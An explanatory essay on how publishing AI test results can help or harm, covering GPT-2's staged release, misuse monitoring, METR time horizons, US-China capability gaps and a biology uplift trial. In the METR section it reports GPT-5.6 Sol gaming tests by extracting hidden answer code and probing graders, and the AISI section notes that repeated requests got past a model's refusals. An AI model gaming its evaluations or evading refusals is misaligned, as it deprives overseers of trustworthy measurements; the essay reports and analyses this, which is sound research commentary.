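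OpenAI released the third size in August, by which time it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did so despite reporting that readers found GPT-2's news articles almost as convincing as real ones, which made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It said that a partner's findings or malicious use could still change its plan for the largest size.

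OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 on November 5, according to Synced (2019), a technology news site. OpenAI said that readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the next-largest version, that there was no strong evidence of misuse, and that the model would help people detect GPT-2's output. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

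| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Mean credibility score (1 to 10) | Accuracy of a simple detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not tested | 88% |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 | not reported |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 | not reported |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 | 74% |

### What OpenAI watched for

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. Their report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), sorts possible attackers into three tiers: people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states.

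The staff found people discussing misuse, but no malicious code and little sign that they understood the technology. These discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI believed that media attention after the February announcement had prompted the discussions, so its warning may have created a small attention hazard.

Four research organizations partnered with OpenAI, some with early access to the larger models. OpenAI's standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The clause addressed the risk that a study of misuse could help someone misuse a model, but it also let OpenAI veto outside research on its own product. That veto is narrower than the confidentiality Tesla claims for its crash records, though OpenAI decided what counted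 as a safety ground.

### How credible readers found the news stories

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news writing. In an early experiment, the three largest models each wrote 20 continuations of a real New York Times article, and a person picked the three or four most readable. Readers rated the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 percent of the time. The rate for the two largest models was around 75 percent, statistically similar to the rate for real Times articles.

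Choosing the best stories by hand hides how often a model writes nonsense, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. Each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

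The scores in the table come from this study. Each step up in model size roughly doubles the number of parameters, but the first step raised the mean score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Of the largest model's 200 readers, 38 gave it a 9 or a 10, compared with 28 for the next size down. If the two models were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

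Readers often noticed mistakes but believed the stories anyway. Accuracy varied more between model sizes than clarity or believability did, but it mattered less to readers than believability, which partly explains why the overall scores were so close. One reader of a story from the smallest model tested, however, objected that it had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Some respondents suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

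The study was limited to a single news event, and the researchers tested the models one after another, so something in the news could have changed readers' answers between rounds. Readers can also believe a story without being persuaded by it. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, found that reading the generated text did little to change people's views on policy.

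### Adapting GPT-2 to extremist writing

Another partner, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute, tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own propaganda. Its researchers collected white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, and Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. They fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection.

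They then gave each copy the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and let it continue. They fed the last sentence back as a new prompt three times and joined the four passages, producing about 50 texts per copy. To check whether the texts matched the ideology, they compared the most distinctive words and used software to group the texts by topic.

The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and their output separated fairly well by ideology. But there were lapses, such as when the white supremacist copy generated a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos presents arguments against Christianity to rebut them.

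These tests measured vocabulary and topics, not whether the text would persuade a reader. An article from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, later noted that nobody had properly evaluated how credible such fine-tuned propaganda could be. According to *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), a later CTEC report, fine-tuning the model also took hours without the best hardware, and a copy trained on one ideology couldn't easily switch to another.

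### Did the results tell a propagandist which size to use?

The published results gave a propagandist some help in choosing a model size. The credibility scores suggest that one who had the 774-million-parameter model would gain little by waiting for the largest. In an earlier version of its report, OpenAI had said that the smaller of the two sometimes produced better text, but follow-up work largely reversed that finding. The published results added little, though, because anyone able to run both models could generate 20 stories with each and read them in an afternoon. CTEC's results were no help in choosing a size, because its researchers compared ideologies.

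The detection results were more useful for this purpose. When the models' word choice was unrestricted, OpenAI's simplest detector correctly classified 88 percent of texts if the smallest model wrote the fakes and 74 percent if the largest did. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. The two largest models were nearly equal in credibility, but a propagandist who also wanted to avoid detection had reason to prefer the bigger one. OpenAI also reported which methods of choosing words made text harder to detect, and that fine-tuning on Amazon reviews lowered a detector's accuracy. A propagandist would have needed a detector and thousands of samples to find this out alone.

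OpenAI drew its main finding on misuse from observing real behavior, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the largest model. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases. This is fairly good evidence about amateurs who plan in public but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, weak evidence about states and organized criminals, who don't. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

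OpenAI's reasoning about credibility has another weakness. In November it treated the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release, but the increase from the May model was 0.84, more than four times as large. If a developer compares each new model only with the last one it released, a series of small increases could lead it to release a model it would never have released in a single step.

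### The argument for giving defenders the model

Critics of OpenAI's caution argued that defenders needed the model too. The best-known example came from Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built a model called Grover to write fake news. Given a headline or an author's name, Grover could write a matching article. Solaiman and colleagues report that the largest version could also identify text from Grover models, with 92 percent accuracy. Zellers's team concluded that releasing large generators would help people defend against them.

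The team also believed that attackers could easily build such a model themselves, so secrecy would mainly hold back defenders. It released its code and dataset, but researchers still had to email for the larger models until the team published them several months later.

Other researchers supplied evidence that GPT-2 was easy to reproduce. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version in August 2019, partly to show that it was possible. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Connor Leahy announced he would release a replica in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

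OpenAI replied that releasing a generator also enables misuse, and that detectors can fail. Its best detector used a different kind of model, not designed for writing, and recognized text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95 percent accuracy, which undercuts the claim that the generator itself is the best detector. When CTEC tested Grover on its extremist texts, Grover was much less accurate than on ordinary GPT-2 output.

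A detector that is 95 percent accurate can also be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both human and GPT-2 posts. It would flag 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and 49,500 that people wrote, so about 84 percent of the flagged posts would be false alarms. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 percent or more.

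CTEC found a more promising use for Grover in investigating networks of accounts. Grover missed most of the extremist texts but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. If it flagged even 1 or 2 percent of a network's posts, investigators would have good reason to suspect the whole network.

Defenders don't always need the model for this work. OpenAI's sample texts let people train detectors for the largest model's output before that model was released. Samples are less useful against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, because defenders need to fine-tune their own copies to practice on. The case for releasing the model itself is therefore strongest for researchers like those at CTEC, and they got access through a partnership.

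### Who gains from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from publication if they can't use the knowledge, or if they would have acquired it anyway by working it out or getting it from each other. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not to do it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

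Which groups a release helps depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific idea mostly helps people who are already very capable. Code helps those who couldn't write it from a paper's description, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model. GPT-2's weights probably helped the middle tier in OpenAI's classification of actors, programmers who could run the model but not train it. States could train their own, and most people on the forums OpenAI monitored couldn't have done much with GPT-2.

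How much defenders benefit depends on whether they already knew about the threat, whether an effective defence exists, how many people will work on one and how hard it is to put in place. In some cases the likely defender is a large company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and may well discover the same thing on its own.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument for publishing that somebody else soon will. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it cited replications in May. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule makes sense for setting norms, since otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by saying that others would. It is less convincing for a developer deciding alone, because withholding a model protects few people once an equivalent is freely available.

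Much of the debate borrowed its terms from computer security. OpenAI called its plan "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of the Brown students criticized OpenAI for waiting several months, because software researchers often wait only about a month.

The analogy is weak because software makers can usually fix a flaw, often within weeks, with a patch that removes it completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. A short delay followed by publication therefore tends to help defenders.

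Attacks that use AI often exploit human habits that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The scam worked because people recognize each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Warning everyone about fake text may also make people stop trusting true reports. OpenAI used its nine-month delay to build a detector and study the risks, but no complete fix existed. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

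Their framework also applies to test results. Publishing the detection results was riskier than publishing the credibility scores, because knowing how a detector fails helps people evade it. But defenders also needed to know about those failures, or they might have trusted a detector that raised mostly false alarms.

### From staged sizes to controlled access

OpenAI couldn't take back a size of GPT-2 once it was released. Later developers tried keeping their models on their own computers and letting people use them remotely, at least at first. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI started this way in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

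OpenAI kept control of its later main models for longer than it did of GPT-2, and in 2025 people used GPT-5 through ChatGPT and other services while OpenAI kept the weights. A weakness in ChatGPT is therefore easier to patch, much like a software flaw, than one in GPT-2 or DeepSeek's R1-0528, which people can download.

Controlled access also makes published results more informative to rivals. Since November 2019, anyone has been able to download all four sizes of GPT-2 and repeat the credibility study. Outsiders can't run a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI has withdrawn, so the company's scores may be the best record of how it behaved. A competitor could learn more from those scores than from GPT-2's, but a criminal could do less with them, because that version is no longer available to use or attack.

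## Published capability scores and the race between developers and states

When OpenAI tested GPT-2, it mostly wanted to know how much harm the model could do. Many of the results testers publish today measure each model's capabilities, such as how long a programming job it can finish. These scores come from tests, not deployment. Governments and the public can use them to see how fast AI is advancing, but developers and states can also use them to see who is ahead. Researchers who fear a race to build powerful AI disagree about whether publishing the scores makes the race worse.

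### Christiano's case for publishing

In 2023 the evaluation team that became METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. Soon afterward Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped start the team, said, speaking for himself, that it should eventually share its test tasks and each agent's results, strengths and weaknesses. He was even willing to share small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

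He expected this information to attract investment and help some researchers progress faster. He thought it would reduce risk anyway, because people who underestimate AI prepare badly for it. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from theft. One that wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use will trust its tests too much. He also thought governments would respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do, unless a disaster got their attention first.

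Christiano thought the harms were smaller than the benefits because publication teaches insiders little. Engineers who work with a model every day already know what it can do, but legislators don't. The people most eager to build bigger models were also already spending so much that making them more eager would have less and less effect. He put the benefits at five to ten times the harms, but called this a wild guess.

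Part of Christiano's argument was that early investment uses up the easy improvements, which slows progress later. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now, through better agents, would delay later progress by half a day. He also guessed that a day later on, when AI is more powerful and more people are working on its risks, is worth about two days now. By those estimates, the gain equals the loss (0.5 × 2 = 1). But he was sympathetic to any estimate from 0 to 0.9 for the later delay, so the result could range from losing a full day to gaining 0.8 of one (0.9 × 2 − 1). He leaned towards thinking that better agents would be good for safety, partly because they work in steps that people can read, but he would have hesitated to speed them up deliberately.

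Christiano conceded that he had not presented a complete or convincing argument. He also said he would become more skeptical of sharing if most people in a relevant community turned out to oppose it.

### What the replies disputed

Two of the most detailed replies agreed that sharing results was good overall, but one disputed the claim about agents. Its author expected developers to train agents on long tasks from start to finish, so that people could no longer follow their work step by step. That would make faster progress on agents more dangerous than Christiano thought, but it wouldn't affect his argument that people prepare badly for what they underestimate.

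In the other reply, the author raised the concern that developers might compete for the best result on the team's tests to show that they had the most capable model. The author suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models. Governments would still learn what AI could do, but no company could advertise a win. A team member answered that the team had done something similar by publishing how many agents completed each task.

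Both methods remove the link between a version and its outcome. This takes away the reason to compete, but it also makes the data less useful. A company choosing a model couldn't tell which one was better, and a regulator couldn't tell which developer to watch.

Others worried that an analysis of an agent's weaknesses might also show how to build a much better one. One respondent suggested considering what people would have tried anyway. If users are about to build a certain agent, testing it first does little harm, but building a better agent than anyone else would have tried might speed up progress. It is hard to tell in advance how much the work would add to what people would have done anyway. Another respondent warned that secrecy could leave safety researchers unaware of developments that everyone building AI was already discussing.

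### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, had already announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

MIRI feared that a better theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and it gave two examples from mathematics to explain why it couldn't tell in advance. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so MIRI would happily share a similar insight with everyone. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing software that can. A similar insight about AI might help people build powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe.

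MIRI also had more ordinary reasons for secrecy. Its researchers said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, and it doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed work. It expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty recruiting researchers and raising money.

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety company, sets out more detailed rules. It divides projects into secret ones, shared only with named people; private ones, shared with particular groups; and public ones. New technical projects that could conceivably advance AI capabilities start as secret. Before the company makes private information public, everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was considering Christiano as one of these outsiders.

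The company limited secrets to a few people because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent.

Conjecture gave five examples of presumed hazards. Three are code, techniques and theories that make training faster. The other two are disclosures that Conjecture uses, or is interested in, a training technique that someone has already published. These disclosures contain no new information about how to train a model, but they are attention hazards because they could lead a competitor to a technique it had overlooked.

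MIRI and Conjecture did not write their policies with test scores in mind. MIRI's fear of unpredictable insights is a weak reason to withhold a single number, such as how many tasks GPT-4 completed. It is a stronger reason to withhold a description of the prompts and tools that helped GPT-4 complete them, which Christiano was willing to publish if it was hard to separate from the results. Conjecture's worry about attention does apply to scores, because a high score can show competitors which approach is working.

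### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known publication is a graph of time horizons. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates how long people need for a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simplified version of the curve is

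chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose that h is four hours and b is 1. The model would then complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably complete four-hour tasks or work alone for four hours. On January 22, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the method's main authors corrected the second misreading and said that many people overstate the measurements' precision. A week later, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

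METR's estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. *How to game the METR plot* gives a wide 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR used the larger set of tasks, its estimate for the same model was 5 hours 20 minutes, so a score can change even when the model doesn't.

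METR uses the horizons to judge risk. It cited the result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement, unlikely to automate AI research or spread copies of itself without permission. Christiano had hoped for this kind of use, but METR's conclusion doesn't show that OpenAI or a government acted differently because of it.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

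On June 26, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal how METR would test its work. Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score these attempts.

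| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Who could make use of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Skeptics of rapid progress and OpenAI's competitors |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Almost anyone, by quoting one end of the interval |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Investors in OpenAI and advocates of a slowdown |

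The last column is hypothetical. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, so an OpenAI competitor could quote that figure. The figure of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, could be presented by an investor as a reason to buy or by a campaigner as a reason to stop AI development.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every seven months, the scoring rule makes as much difference as two and a half years of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

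The press handled this result well. Transformer gave the lowest and highest results, noted that leaving out the cheating attempts made the estimate too uncertain to use, and explained why the spread discredits the measurement. eWeek put the problem in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR had made this coverage easier by publishing every version of the score together. If it had published only the 11.3 hours from its usual rule, readers could not have known how much the score depended on that rule.

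OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on information it hadn't made public, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Developers with this power could approve flattering scores and hold back others, which would help them promote their models but make published scores less reliable for governments.

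Christiano had written that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend. Sol's cheating counts against that. But METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment, which fits Christiano's warning about developers who wrongly assume that a model can't recognize a test. Sol's behavior therefore appears to strengthen his case for publishing what testers find, although his case for better agents looks weaker than it did in 2023.

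### Who cites the graph, and whether it moves money

*Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, collects examples of people citing METR's graph. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that optimists used it to claim that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety used it as evidence of approaching disaster. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted stronger safeguards, cited evidence of this kind to governments. In the Atlantic, Rogé Karma used the graph as evidence that AI investment is not a bubble.

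In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". They projected that agents would reliably do a person's full day of work by 2028 and a century of work by 2037. This extends the trend very far beyond the tests, in which 31 tasks took a person eight hours or more. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, perhaps not entirely seriously, called the graph "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend".

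Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's software tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical experts, every model's time horizon would be double what it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, as long as the sample was slower by the same factor on short and long tasks. The objection about unrealistic tasks is more serious for investors, because a model could keep improving on METR's tasks without improving as much at real work.

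These examples are good evidence that people cite the scores, but the evidence that the scores changed anyone's investment is much weaker. *Measuring is not enough anymore* infers that the graph probably brought in more venture funding, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another. *How to game the METR plot* also suspects that the graph influenced significant investments, "but I’ve not been in any boardrooms". Ben's Bites' *A look at the AI nonprofit METR*, which summarizes Roose's article, says that Wall Street investors use time horizons to track progress. None of them identifies an investment that somebody made or increased because of a time horizon. An investor's internal memo or a rise in funding straight after METR published a surprising score would be better evidence.

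The release of DeepSeek's R1 briefly reduced the market value of US technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But investors were reacting to the model's low cost as well as its capability, so the fall in share prices doesn't show how much the published scores contributed.

*Measuring is not enough anymore* also compares the graph to Moore's law, the forecast of steady progress in computer chips. Gordon Moore, a chip company founder, said in 2000 that the forecast had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy because every company invested enough to keep up with it. AI developers might likewise treat METR's trend as a schedule.

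One reply to the essay pointed out that METR first published the graph in March 2025, so it can't have influenced models released before then. It may still have influenced later ones. The reply also argued that progress depends on computing power and not on what anyone wants. But somebody has to pay for the computing power, and people who believe in the trend may spend more on it.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, suggested that if METR's time-horizon graph were mainly speeding up the race, companies would ask METR how to improve their agents, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked company plans would include time-horizon targets. The researcher didn't think the world looked like that. Someone at a leading developer said that the company cared about long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark. This testimony is useful, but both people have an interest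 in the answer, and companies could have such plans without their leaking.

METR has tried to make the graph less useful for competition by not publishing a leaderboard, keeping many tasks private, and not coloring the models by company. These measures are milder versions of the 2023 proposal to leave out individual models' results. They probably discourage casual comparisons, but anyone can still look up two models and see which has the longer horizon.

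Research on benchmarks gives some reason to think that scores affect what developers do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of earlier studies, found that companies use scores to attract customers and investors, so they at least expect scores to matter. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses a theoretical model to show that developers gain more from improving a skill when a ranking gives it more weight. In the paper's data, developers became more similar in overall performance but kept different strengths. The paper says the data do not establish that evaluation caused this.

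Scores could also affect safety by showing a developer that it is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind in a simplified AI race game were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Hiding the scores might not make developers more careful, because a developer that can't see its competitors' results may assume that it is losing.

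### How far behind is China?

States also use capability scores to judge each other. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which their developers control. It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI looked for an older closed model that did about as well on its cybersecurity tests, then counted the months between the two release dates. It estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

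AISI tested models on a set of 70 short tasks, on which each model had five attempts, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

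AISI says that these results don't support conclusions about other capabilities or predict whether open models will match the latest jumps by closed ones. It also says that it is uncertain whether the gap between open and closed models will change.

NDTV reported the finding as Chinese models catching up with "America's frontier systems" and didn't mention that AISI had tested only cyber skills. It also turned a comparison between open and closed models into one between countries, although Chinese companies have closed models too, and NDTV itself mentioned one that Alibaba had not yet made open. An executive told NDTV that the gap had shrunk from ten months to four and would soon disappear. The old estimates ranged from six to ten months and the new ones from four to seven, so he had compared the longest old estimate with the shortest new one. Comparing the shortest old estimate with the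 longest new one would show the gap growing from six months to seven.

Other outlets were more careful. The Decoder specified cyber performance in its headline, *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Semafor's headline, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), was general, but the article's first sentence mentioned cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributed the broader claim to a separate report by Mozilla.

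DeepSeek presented V4-Pro as roughly level with current US models. But according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI, which tests models for the US government, found that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models and that the gap was widening. An index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, showed a fairly steady gap.

| Tester | What it tested | Chinese model | Estimated lag |
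|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |

These results are compatible because the tests differ, but each suits a different argument. A politician who wants to spend more on US AI can quote the four-month gap, while one who wants to show that US policy is working can quote eight months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) used a percentage instead, claiming that the best Chinese models were only around 3 percent behind, the smallest gap on record. A small percentage can still represent a long time. If the best score rises by 6 percent a year,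 a 3 percent gap is about six months.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Soon after the model's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tests. By then David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had argued that the latest Chinese advances showed that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, NDTV reports.

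AISI's results could also help criminals. An attacker can learn from them which downloadable model is best at hacking, that a long simulated attack costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and $85 with Claude, and that repeating a request was enough to get past the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals. This is an enemy hazard, though a skilled attacker could discover most of it cheaply by trying the models. AISI published the gap because defenders need to know how long they have to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

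Chinese developers probably gain less from the scores than from access to US models. The Korea Times reports that in September the FBI and two other US agencies accused them of extracting capabilities from those models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation can give a developer some of a model's capability, while a score can show it what to work on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a difficult shared test can become a target for rival states, but considers the risk of developing benchmarks together limited. Tests of offensive cyber skills are an exception, since working on them together may require each side to reveal sensitive information.

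A slowdown is the policy with the strongest case for depending on the size of the gap. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as US companies lead China's. On that view, a four-month lead allows half as long a slowdown as an eight-month one, so the choice of test used to measure the lead matters a great deal. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that numbers "don't drive decisions". Over the previous year, evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet Americans kept saying that China was catching up or winning, pointing instead to its engineers, electricity or data.

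Qian describes perceptions and doesn't trace how officials reached any particular decision. There is no good evidence that AISI's finding changed a policy or that METR's graph changed an investment. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

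## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

Capability scores like those in METR's graph measure what a model can do by itself. Safety researchers also want to know its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. They are especially concerned with biology, where a malicious group might use AI in place of scientists it doesn't have. A high score doesn't guarantee much uplift. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not know what to ask or how to use the answer.

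### How an uplift trial works

Researchers run an uplift trial much like a trial of a new drug. They recruit people with similar experience and divide them into two groups at random. The control group may use the internet, and the other group may use the internet and AI. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and assessors who don't know who had AI decide who succeeded. The uplift is then a ratio:

success rate with AI ÷ success rate with the internet only

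A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate. Because people don't choose their group, talent and motivation should be spread about evenly between the groups.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The 77 people in the AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

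The researchers set five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions. To keep the trial safe, they separated the tasks and used a virus that doesn't cause disease. They registered in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks, so they couldn't pick a more striking measure afterward.

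### What the novices achieved

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the result isn't evidence that AI hindered people. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

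| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biggest gap in success rates was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap in success rates at least that large in its favor about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80 against 63 percent) and statistically significant. But people who are making no progress may stop coming, so excluding those who missed more sessions undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

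So few people finished the harder tasks that the planned analysis was uninformative, and the researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore lower the success rate, although they put the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The combined analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers did not plan it in advance.

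The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, they would have needed about 350 people in each group, by the method they used to plan the trial.

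Tests on a screen give a very different impression from the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, or roughly three and a half times as high, which is still a large effect. However, answering questions takes no manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique.

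A company that wants looser rules could quote the laboratory result, and a campaigner who wants tighter rules could quote the fourfold figure. A lawmaker could not learn from either result alone how much AI helps someone who has to do the work by hand.

### Why the result dates quickly

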